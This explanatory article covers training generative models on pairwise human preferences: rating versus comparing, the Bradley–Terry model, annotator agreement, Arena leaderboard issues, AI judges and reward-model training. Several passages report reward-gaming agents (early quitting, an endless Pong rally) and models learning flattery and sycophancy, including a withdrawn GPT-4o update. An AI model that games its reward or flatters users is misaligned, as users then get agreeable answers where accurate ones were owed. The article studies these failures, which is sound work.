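# Training language, image and video models on pairwise human preferences

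## Why train a generative model on comparisons instead of scores?

Preference training uses people's choices to adjust a generative model, a program that produces text, images or video. A person sees two outputs for the same prompt (the request or other input given to the model) and picks the better one. The recorded choice is a label, and the two outputs with their label make up a preference pair. Training on thousands of these pairs makes the model more likely to produce the sort of output people pick. Researchers usually classify this practice as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, say it played a central role in InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI language model that preceded ChatGPT.

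A formula for quality would be far cheaper than asking people, but nobody has one. For summaries, the usual automatic measure is ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases a summary shares with one that a person wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) calls ROUGE a rough proxy, and critics have long noted that it correlates poorly with human judgment. Training a model on a bad formula can also do harm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions game-playing programs that learned to quit early because quitting avoided negative points.

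Another option is supervised fine-tuning, in which people write good outputs and the model is trained further to reproduce them. This can improve a model a lot, but as Stiennon and colleagues point out, the training objective doesn't distinguish between making up a fact and choosing the wrong synonym, and it pulls the model towards careless examples as well as good ones. Someone also has to write the examples, and most people can tell which of two poems is better without being able to write either.

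So the judgment has to come from people looking at outputs, and they can deliver it as a rating or as a choice.

### What people do better when they compare

To rate an output, an annotator has to keep a scale in mind. Two annotators can give the same output a 3 and a 4, and an output that one annotator rated 3 on Monday might have received a 4 on Friday, after a run of bad outputs. *ACUTE-EVAL* (2019), which proposes a method for comparing chatbots, lists differences in annotators' bias and variance among the problems with numerical scores. Annotators don't need such a scale to choose between two outputs on the same screen, as *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues for dialogues.

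In theory, ratings should work better than comparisons. Two ratings show which item is higher, so they seem to contain all the information in a comparison and more. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* using Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 people, randomly assigning each person either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. They then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. For the two tasks with no right answer, which involved taglines and search results, they counted how often people disagreed.

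| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Counting spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
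| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |

Comparing beat scoring every time, so people evidently do not compare two things by scoring each and subtracting. The time savings may come partly from asking for fewer answers, since the comparison version presented the same questions two at a time and so probably asked for about half as many. Time also fell by roughly half in four of the tasks, and by much more only for spelling and distances.

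A choice still carries less information than a score, because it gives one bit rather than a number out of a hundred. Shah and colleagues worked out when the lower noise of comparisons makes up for this. With d items and a large number n of ratings spread evenly over them, the best achievable squared error per item is dσ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise in one rating. The error for comparisons has the same form, with the noise of a comparison in place of the noise of a rating, up to factors that depend on how far apart the items are. Comparisons therefore give a smaller error when people make them reliably enough.

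Most of those tasks had correct answers, and the one closest to taste, the taglines, showed the smallest difference. Paintings are a better test of taste. In *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, Checco and Demartini (2016) had 600 crowd workers judge ten popular paintings with stars, with any numbers they chose and in pairs, then showed each worker the three resulting rankings unlabelled. Leaving out ties, 243 workers thought the ranking from pairs fitted their taste best, against 107 for stars and 98 for numbers. But the pairs took 45 judgments and each of the other methods took ten, so the extra judgments may explain the result. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) had fifteen experts judge 150 Chinese paintings both in pairs and with ratings. Agreement between experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.795 for pairs and 0.697 for ratings, and it was still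 higher for pairs when the researchers equalised the number of judgments.

Choices and ratings may reflect different judgments of quality, even when people evaluate the same responses. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both for the same language-model responses and found that they disagreed in 58% of 500 human comparisons. Some of this disagreement comes from counting two equal ratings as a disagreement whenever the person choosing picked a winner, and the disputed responses tended to be close in quality. But annotators also seemed to use different criteria, giving higher ratings to denser responses and favouring accuracy when choosing. Comparison may also introduce distortions. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), which mainly concerns AI judges, warns that putting two responses side by side amplifies unimportant differences in tone or style.

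### What a choice leaves out

Liu and colleagues give a preference pair from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback, in which a person asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change and the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer. The label doesn't record whether that was because the name was right, the answer was fuller, or it included the advice to check, so a model trained on it could learn to favor any of the three.

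The label also doesn't record how good the winner was. *To Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), a comparison of evaluation methods for computer-generated gestures, gives the example of a poor output that reliably beats a very poor one.

Comparisons don't record how much better one response is than the other, and this is probably the most important information they lose for training. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that no method using only choices can always find the model its developer would like best. The proof considers two models that differ on two prompts, one better on the first prompt and the other better on the second. Two developers agree about which response to each prompt is better, but one cares mostly about the first prompt (perhaps because it concerns a dangerous medical error) and the other mostly about the second. Their labels are identical, so any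 algorithm must give both developers the same model, which is the wrong one for one of them.

Whitfill and Slocum's remedy was to ask annotators how much they would pay for the better response. They gathered more than 25,000 such judgments, which annotators said took 6–10% longer than plain choices. In a test small enough for people to compare two whole models, training on the amounts picked the model they preferred 90% of the time, against 83% for training on choices. The money was hypothetical, and on a standard chatbot benchmark the win rate against GPT-4 rose from 3.8% to 5.9%, so the evidence of practical benefit is still weak. A milder remedy is to collect both comparisons and ratings. Zhao and colleagues used choices to order the paintings and ratings on which the experts agreed to set the scale. *The Benefits of Diversity* (2026) recommends cheap ratings for a rough picture and more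 expensive comparisons to separate the top items.

### From choices to scores: the Bradley–Terry model

Training needs a rule that connects choices to numbers. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which assigns each output a hidden score r and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the gap is 0, e^0 is 1, and A wins 1/(1 + 1) = 50% of the time. A gap of 1 in A's favor gives 1/(1 + 0.37), or 73%, and a gap of 2 gives 1/(1 + 0.14), or 88%. If A's score is lower by 1, A wins 27% of the time.

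Gaps between scores add up, so the model makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. Suppose people choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Both gaps are 1, so the gap between A and C must be 2, and the model predicts that people will choose A over C 88% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the predicted preferences. If outputs A and B score 3 and 2, the predicted chance that A is preferred is 73%, and it is the same for scores of 103 and 102, because (r_A + 100) − (r_B + 100) is still r_A − r_B. The scale has no natural zero, so you can't tell from a score alone whether an output is good. Stiennon and colleagues set a zero by shifting the scores so that summaries written by people averaged 0. When both outputs in every pair answer the same prompt, as they normally do, the constant can even differ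 between prompts without changing any prediction.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe what must be true of annotators for the Bradley-Terry formula to hold. Each output must have one fixed score for its prompt. Each annotator must perceive that score plus a personal bias, and pick the output with the higher perceived score. The difference between an annotator's biases for the two outputs must follow a logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails than the normal distribution. The spread of that distribution must be the same for every pair.

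These assumptions are open to doubt. A single fixed score can't represent cycles, in which people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Assuming a constant spread allows a win percentage to be used as a measure of the size of an improvement, but Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone will reject both an obvious spelling error and dangerous health advice, so the model scores the two corrections alike. Sun and colleagues offer a partial defence, arguing that a scoring method only has to get the order right. That works for picking the best of several responses to one prompt. It works less well for training, where the sizes of the gaps matter because a gain on one prompt is constantly traded against a loss on another.

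Estimating an output's score separately takes many comparisons involving that output. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of competing language models, had more than 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models by Sun and colleagues' count, an average of over 26,000 per model. In preference training, however, each output typically appears in only one comparison, which is far too few. Developers therefore train a reward model, a network that takes in a prompt and an output and returns a single score. It learns from all the preference pairs together which features preferred outputs tend to have, so it can score outputs that no person has seen.

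### One prompt through the loop

Stiennon and colleagues trained models to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. In one post, a twenty-year-old man asks for tips for his first ever date, which is at the beach the next day.

Before anyone compares outputs, a language model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text, then learns to summarise through supervised fine-tuning on summaries by Reddit users. The result is the first policy. "Policy" means the model in training, treated as a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. A frozen copy of this first policy becomes the reference model.

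The post is the prompt, and the policy generates two summaries. One covers the beach, the girl the poster met a few days ago and what to bring. The other adds that this is his first date and that he is nervous. Suppose the annotator picks the second, but the reward model had scored the first 1 and the second 0, which gives the second a 27% chance of being preferred. Fitting the reward model to the label raises the second score relative to the first. One label changes the scores very little, but the published dataset has 64,832 comparisons.

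Next the policy generates summaries of many posts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the policy more likely to produce the kind that score well. A KL penalty limits this change by growing as the policy's output distribution moves away from the reference model's. People then compare new summaries from the updated policy, and the cycle repeats.

Researchers test whether the training helped by asking people to compare outputs again. They report a win rate, the share of comparisons in which people prefer a model's output to the alternative. After preference training, a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable weights) had a 61% win rate against summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. A model ten times its size with only supervised fine-tuning had a 43% win rate against the same summaries. Some of the gain came from writing longer summaries,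 and adjusting for length lowers the preference-trained models' win rates by about five percentage points.

### From handwriting samples to image generators

The statistical methods for learning from comparisons are much older than generative models. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone showed how to place items such as weights and handwriting specimens on a scale by having people compare them two at a time. His model assumed normally distributed noise. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the logistic version in 1952, though the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had studied it in the 1920s. Researchers later applied the idea to search engines, which learned to rank results from users' clicks. In 2011 two research groups independently introduced preference-based reinforcement learning, in which a program learns behaviour from comparisons instead of numerical rewards.

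*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) made learning from comparisons work with modern neural networks. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and took three to five seconds to choose the better one. A reward model learned to predict their choices while the program controlling the robot or playing the game trained to maximize the predicted reward. To allow for mistakes, the researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random, so even a much worse clip kept a 5% chance of being chosen. With 700 comparisons, the system nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the true reward, on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results on seven Atari games were mixed even with 5,500 comparisons, and on Qbert the program never got past the first level. The system also taught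 a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had a reward formula, from 900 comparisons made in under an hour.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also tested replacing people's choices between clips with each clip's true total reward, in effect a perfect rating. Comparisons still worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the rewards varied so widely in scale, but neither method was consistently ahead on Atari. Another test collected all the labels at the start of training. In Pong, this sometimes produced a player that avoided losing points but never tried to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. The early labels covered only early behaviour, which is why the method collects more labels from people as training continues.

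Researchers next trained language models on comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) got good results on text style with 5,000 comparisons. Their summarising models, trained on 60,000 comparisons, mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Annotators liked that, perhaps because copied sentences are easy to check. Stiennon and colleagues' work with Reddit posts followed in 2020 and InstructGPT in 2022, and by 2023 researchers were also training image generators on human feedback.

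## Who compares the outputs, and how reliable are their choices?

Developers get comparisons of text from paid annotators, users of their own chatbots, public voting sites and, increasingly, other AI models. The preference pairs look the same whatever their source, so to decide how far to trust them, a developer needs to know who made the choices, what instructions they had and how much time they spent.

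Companies publish little about who compares the outputs or how reliable their choices are. In his online textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Nathan Lambert calls data collection one of the most opaque parts of the process. He knows of no open model whose developer has released both the full human preference data and the methods for collecting it.

### From a prompt to a label

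Someone first has to supply a prompt. OpenAI took most of the prompts for InstructGPT from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model. Meta asked annotators to write their own for Llama 2, a family of models it released in 2023. An annotator who writes the prompt can carry on a conversation, replying to the answer they preferred and then comparing two more. But people who ask a leading question may favour the answer that agrees with them, and Lambert considers it an open question whether the person who wrote the prompt should judge the responses. Having one person write the prompts and another judge the responses makes long conversations impractical, because the second person would have to be ready to judge every turn.

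The model then generates two responses. Language models choose each word partly at random, so running one twice on the same prompt usually gives two different responses. If the responses are too similar, the annotator's choice is close to random. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes getting more variety by sampling from two versions of the model and by changing the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely words.

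On an early Anthropic screen that Lambert reproduces, the annotator chats with the model and picks one of two candidate replies at the bottom of the conversation. The annotator can also write notes and rate the whole conversation. Many screens ask how strongly the annotator prefers the chosen output. A five-point scale runs from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, while Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint and so forces a choice. Developers often discard the extra detail. Anthropic reduced its eight points to a win or loss before training, and *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback types, says that developers typically discard ties or give them a neutral label.

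The strength of a preference indicates how predictable it is. Meta's annotators rated each preferred output as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). A reward model trained on their choices agreed with about 81% of the "significantly better" labels on helpfulness, but only 55% of the "negligibly better" ones. So a large part of an ordinary preference dataset consists of choices that are hardly more predictable than a coin toss, and without the strength ratings they can't be told apart from the clear cases.

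Annotators also need to know what "better" means. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, using a screening test that checked, among other things, whether candidates ranked responses as the researchers did (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). They told the contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. By contrast, in its first large collection, Anthropic told crowdworkers little about what "helpful" meant and let them use their own judgment.

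### Why the data arrive in batches

Labels on text go out of date as the model being trained changes, as they did for the Pong player trained only on early labels. Developers therefore prefer on-policy pairs, in which both outputs come from the model's current version. Lambert notes that the need for such pairs isn't well documented, and that people use the term loosely for text, often meaning only that the outputs come from the same family of models.

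For Llama 2, Meta collected more than 1.4 million comparisons in 14 weekly batches. It trained new versions of the chat model as the batches came in, so that later annotators judged better responses. Anthropic had already followed a roughly weekly schedule in 2022.

Buying comparisons from an outside vendor is awkward. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 under which the vendor delivers weekly batches over six weeks. In the first weeks, the two companies refine long instructions full of corner cases, and the developer expects to discard more of the data than it will later. By week four or five, the labels should be visibly improving the model. If they aren't, the contract still continues, and the annotators keep comparing outputs from a model its developers have little confidence in. Postponing the work is also hard, because vendors book scarce experts in mathematics and coding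 weeks ahead. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that were never used to train a final model.

Teams that can't afford any of this can use offline data, which are preference pairs that someone else has already collected. Lambert names Nvidia's HelpSteer series as the largest recent releases of human preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) contains more than 40,000 pairs covering general chat, science, code and several languages, and several annotators judged each pair on a seven-point scale. The dataset is far smaller than Meta's private collection, and its responses come from many different models, so the pairs are off-policy for anyone who downloads them.

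*Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* analysed the public dataset HelpSteer3 and found that the annotators' plain choices held most of the information needed to recover their combined preference. Scores and written comments added only a little. This is not very surprising, since a plain choice is nearly the same thing as the combined preference. According to the same survey, comments help more with narrower aims, such as finding the step where a chain of reasoning went wrong.

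### How often two people pick the same response

Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time. Trained annotators do somewhat better. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with each other about 73% of the time. In the earlier work on Reddit summaries, the researchers agreed with each other at the same rate, and with their annotators 77% of the time. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) found in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* that Anthropic's researchers agreed with its lightly instructed crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

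A simple model shows what these figures imply about a single label. Suppose that every pair has a truly better response and that each annotator finds it with probability p, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 73% gives p ≈ 0.84, and agreement of 63% gives p ≈ 0.75. On these assumptions, about one InstructGPT label in six is wrong, so even a flawless judge would match only 84% of the labels. A majority vote of three people would raise the share of correct labels from 84% to about 93%, but the same money would pay for single labels on three times as many pairs.

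These assumptions are optimistic. Annotators make many of the same mistakes because long, fluent answers mislead all of them, and majority voting doesn't correct shared mistakes. On many prompts, there may also be no better response. If one person wants a short answer and another wants a thorough one, their disagreement reflects a real difference in taste, which agreement rates can't distinguish from noise.

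Agreement rates also depend on which pairs the researchers chose. Agreement is higher when the two outputs differ a lot in quality, and when researchers drop the pairs on which annotators disagreed. A dataset with 90% agreement may have better annotators than one with 70%, or just easier comparisons.

### Users and voters

Companies can collect comparisons much more cheaply from the users of their products. ChatGPT sometimes shows a user two answers and asks which is better, and image generators such as Midjourney learn from which of several pictures a user selects. Users ask real questions and often know what they wanted, while an annotator working from someone else's prompt has to guess. But users get no instructions, they may click on anything to dismiss the question, and nobody checks whether they read both answers. Lambert shows a ChatGPT comparison in which the two answers were so similar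 in content that a preference for either would mean little.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons collect even more feedback, but each click rates a single response, so it doesn't produce a preference pair. Training on these clicks also rewards whatever pleases people at the time. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that had been holding flattery in check.

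Public voting sites publish information that companies keep private. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, a visitor types any prompt and gets answers from two anonymous models. The visitor votes for one answer or a tie, and only then sees the models' names. The site ranks the models by their scores from a Bradley–Terry model fitted to the votes. In the paper *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) had graduate students carefully re-judge a sample of the votes. Voters agreed with these experts 72–83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79–90% of the time. Anonymous visitors were thus only somewhat less reliable than the experts, at least on pairs where one model was usually much stronger.

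So the individual votes are reasonable, but the way companies used the ranking caused problems. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million votes on 243 models, from January 2024 to April 2025. It found that a few large companies could test many private versions of a model on the site and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

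Publishing the best of many scores inflates the result even when all the versions are equally good. Suppose a company submits 27 identical copies of a model, and the site's measurement of each is typically off by five points. The highest score will be about ten points too high on average. When Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice, the two copies finished 17 points apart, with other models ranked between them. On Arena's scale, a ten-point lead means winning about 51% of votes, which is a trivial difference to a user but can move a model up several places near the top of the table.

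Their other main complaint was that the site's data was shared unevenly. By their estimate, Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the votes and prompts, while 83 open-weight models (models anyone can download) shared about 30%. To see whether this mattered, they trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, an automated test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the site, though that doesn't affect the calculations.

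LMArena's operators replied that any developer could test models before release, and that this helped developers find the version people liked best. They estimated that picking the best score from 50 tests, with 3,000 votes each, inflated it by about 11 points, and said the inflation faded once the released model collected new votes. They also objected that ArenaHard uses an AI judge on a fixed set of prompts, so gains there might not carry over to the live ranking. They disputed the paper's count of open models as well.

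The operators are right that new votes correct a score that was high by luck. But a company with 27 attempts usually submits different versions, so it can try 27 styles and keep the one voters like. More votes won't remove that advantage, because voters really do prefer that style. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta had tuned for conversation, reached second place on the site in April 2025. The version Meta released came in around 32nd.

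### What people reward besides quality

Voters prefer longer answers. When the site's operators added measures of style to their Bradley–Terry model in 2024, length had the largest effect, with a coefficient of about 0.25, compared with 0.03 or less for lists, headings and bold text. Adjusting for style moved some small, verbose models well down the ranking. The adjustment is rough because longer answers sometimes contain more of what the user asked for, and it removes some of the credit for that too.

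A confident tone is harder to correct for. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had models write answers in a more or less assertive tone and asked annotators to mark the errors. The annotators missed more factual errors in the assertive answers. The tone affected their judgment of the facts, not only their taste in style, so a separate question about accuracy wouldn't have corrected for it.

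People also like to hear that they are right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues analysed about 15,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs and found that, other things being equal, matching the user's beliefs raised a response's chance of being preferred by about six percentage points, one of the strongest effects they measured. Training pushes in the same direction across every prompt, so a model optimised hard enough can learn to agree with users habitually even if its raters favour agreement only slightly.

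Lambert also describes a bias towards responses with a good opening, since the first few words can count for more than the rest, and notes that users may think a reasoning model less intelligent if it answers too fast. The order of the two responses can also affect the choice. Developers can address this by having the software randomly decide which response goes on the left, so that a preference for the left adds noise without favouring any kind of response. Similar randomisation doesn't work for length or tone, because they are part of the responses themselves.

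### Replacing the annotators with a model

For some prompts, nobody needs to compare the outputs. A correct answer to a mathematics problem can serve as the winner and an incorrect one as the loser. Lambert describes another method, in which a model writes one poem about a goldfish with the instruction to start every sentence with "g" and a second poem without it. For the prompt that includes the instruction, the first poem is the winner and the second is the loser.

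When quality is a matter of judgment, a developer can use a second language model in place of a human annotator. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) describe the method in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback). The judge model receives instructions, the prompt and the two responses, numbered 1 and 2, and must output the number of the better one. Software reads the probability the model assigns to each number, so the label can be 70/30, whereas a person's would simply name the winner. The software then swaps the responses, repeats the process and averages the two results. The swap matters because the smallest judge they tested favoured the same position in both orders on 56% of pairs, and the largest on 18%.

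The researchers then trained one policy on AI labels and another on human labels. People preferred the AI-label policy's summaries to those of a model with only supervised fine-tuning 71% of the time, and the human-label policy's summaries 73% of the time. When people compared the two policies directly, they preferred each half the time. On a test of harmlessness, 88% of the AI-label policy's answers were harmless, compared with 76% of the human-label policy's. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

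In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of pairs, excluding ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. A model can agree with people more than they agree with each other because each person has quirks, and a judge without those quirks will match the average person better than another person does.

The weakness of AI labels is that they all share one model's errors. If a thousand annotators each have slightly different biases, most of their errors average out over a large dataset. A single judge model that overrates bullet points will overrate them throughout the dataset, and its agreement rate may still be high. Using a model also doesn't remove human biases, since the judge was trained on human writing and, usually, on human preference labels.

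Developers have nonetheless switched to AI labels on a large scale. DeepSeek's 2025 report on its R1 model describes a helpfulness reward model trained on 66,000 pairs of responses. Another DeepSeek model had judged each pair four times with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek had discarded pairs without a clear difference. For Olmo 3, also from 2025, the Allen Institute for AI used no judge. It took the winning responses from a large model and the losing ones from a much smaller model, assuming that the large one is usually better. Lambert notes that for most of the leading commercial models, nobody outside the companies knows the mix of human and AI labels.

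One compromise is to have people check a small part of the data and let models extend their work to the rest. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) started from a pool of 40 million preference pairs. Annotators checked a small share of them thoroughly, using search engines and AI assistants. Language models then labelled further pairs, given similar human-checked examples, and reward models trained on the verified data helped decide which of the remaining pairs to keep, flip or drop. This left about 26 million pairs, and reward models trained on them led on seven standard tests.

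Careful selection seems to have mattered more than volume. In an earlier round, an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 curated pairs, under 2% of the pool at that stage, beat the best open 70-billion-parameter reward models. These tests mostly measure whether a reward model picks the response that their makers considered better, so they are weaker evidence of how good a policy trained with it would be.

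### When only experts can judge

Summaries and chatbot replies are fairly easy to assess, but AI judges would save the most money on work that only specialists can evaluate, where even the specialists may disagree. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* (August 2026), using proposals for AI safety research. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

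The first scores were close to useless as labels. When one researcher preferred proposal A to proposal B, another agreed only 53% of the time. Discussion didn't help overall, as agreement across all the revised scores was 49%. But among judgments that the researchers marked as strongly confident, agreement rose from 59% before discussion to 68% after it, though the second figure is based on only 65 comparisons.

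Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers had disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a short conversation can correct. More careful reading wouldn't resolve the 23% that came from different expectations about how well a technique would work, or the 21% that came from giving different weights to importance, novelty and feasibility.

To get a usable test, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident judgments made after discussion and pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs. They estimated that other researchers would match these labels 77% of the time. For many pairs, no second researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate combines scores from different people. According to the *TASTE* announcement on the discussion site LessWrong, the more usual calculation gives 83% but covers only 50 of the pairs.

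The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels. With 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so even this result is barely distinguishable from guessing. None of the other models was clearly better than chance. Swapping the order of the two proposals moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points, so the order bias that RLAIF reported in small judges in 2023 persists.

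When both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models tended to pick the one that answered it more directly, and this habit caused much of Fable 5's shortfall. The researchers' instructions, which the models also saw, said not to focus on directness. Fable 5 matched 69% of the labels on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy on the same-question pairs rose by 17 points. So an AI judge can do respectably on one kind of pair and worse than chance on another, a difference that its overall accuracy doesn't show.

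The comparison with people is also a bit unfair to the models. The labels came from researchers who had talked to a colleague, and before those talks the researchers barely agreed with each other. When a reader on LessWrong raised this objection, one of the researchers behind the test accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Another reader worked out that each proposal got about ten minutes of a researcher's time, which is hardly enough to form a considered opinion.

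A low score on TASTE doesn't necessarily mean poor judgment, either. When a model and a researcher disagree about a proposal, TASTE counts the researcher's choice as correct, even if the experiment would have proved the model right. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures research skill by results instead. A model designs a series of experiments on a fixed problem, a separate coding agent runs them, and the score depends on how much computing it takes to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert on each task, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, though designing experiments is a different task from choosing between proposals.

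## How does a reward model turn comparisons into a better language model?

The standard method first fits the reward model to people's choices, then uses its scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning. People's choices affect the language model only through those scores, so it can learn the reward model's mistakes along with people's preferences.

### Training the reward model

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns the text so far into a long list of numbers, which has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, according to Liu and colleagues. The model's last layer converts this list into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers usually take the model from supervised fine-tuning and replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number. The new layer multiplies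 each number in the list by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights start out random, but the layers below already represent a lot about language, which is probably why tens of thousands of comparisons are enough.

For each preference pair, the reward model scores both outputs, and training adjusts the network to reduce this loss:

loss = −log σ(r_winner − r_loser)

Under the Bradley–Terry model, σ(r_winner − r_loser) is the probability of the annotator's actual choice, so the loss is small when the reward model gave that choice a high probability. Suppose it scores output A at 1.2 and output B at 0.2. The gap of 1 gives a predicted 73% chance that a person picks A. The loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31, if the annotator picks A, and −log 0.27, or 1.31, if the annotator picks B. A reward model that gave every output the same score would have a loss of 0.69 on every pair.

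How far a label moves the scores depends on the probability that the reward model gave to the outcome that didn't happen. If A wins, that probability is 0.27, so with a step size of 0.1, training would raise A's score from 1.2 to about 1.23 and lower B's from 0.2 to about 0.17. If B wins, the probability is 0.73, so training would lower A's score to about 1.13 and raise B's to about 0.27. The surprising label therefore moves the scores nearly three times as far as the expected one. In practice, training changes the network's weights and not the scores themselves, so the scores of similar outputs move too.

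This also explains how labels that only name a winner can produce gaps of a definite size. Suppose 100 people judge the same pair and 73 pick A. When the gap is 1, those 73 labels widen it with a total force of 73 × 0.27, or about 20. The other 27 labels narrow it with a force of 27 × 0.73, which is also about 20, so the gap stays at 1. With one label per pair, the same balancing happens across similar pairs. But if all the labels on some kind of pair agree, none of them narrow the gap, and it keeps growing for as long as training continues.

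To get more comparisons from each prompt when training InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to rank between four and nine outputs. A ranking of nine outputs contains 36 pairs, and each output appears in eight of them. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass over the data, fitting the training examples at the expense of accuracy on new ones. Putting all of a prompt's pairs into the same training step solved this. It also took less computation, because the network processed each output only once.

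### How well the scores predict people's choices

InstructGPT's reward model predicted 72% of the choices by annotators whose labels it had trained on and 70% of the choices by new annotators. Both figures are close to the 73% rate at which annotators agreed with each other, but well below the 84% that a flawless judge could reach under the simple assumptions used earlier. The small drop for new annotators means the model had learned more than the habits of particular people.

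Stiennon and colleagues tested their reward model on summaries that annotators had improved with small edits. The model scored the edited version higher 83% of the time, and a separate group of people preferred it 84% of the time. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, so that it said the wrong person did something, the model scored the original higher 97% of the time. But when an improvement made the summary shorter, the model scored the edited version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time. A policy trained on these scores may therefore learn to write longer summaries than people want.

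Reward models improve slowly with more comparisons. In the same experiments, doubling the number of comparisons raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, and doubling the size of the network raised it by about 1.8. At that rate, another 64,000 comparisons would have raised accuracy by about one point.

### The reward and the penalty

The second stage looks for the policy π that maximises

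E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is an output that the policy generates for it, and π_ref is the reference model. The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs, and the second is the KL penalty. To measure the KL divergence, you sample outputs from the policy and average log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), which compares how likely the two models were to produce each output. The divergence is zero if the models are identical and grows as they become more different. The number β sets how heavily the objective penalizes it.

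In practice, developers subtract the penalty from each output's score. If the policy is ten times as likely as the reference model to produce some output, the log of the ratio is 2.3. With β at 0.1, the output's score drops by 0.23.

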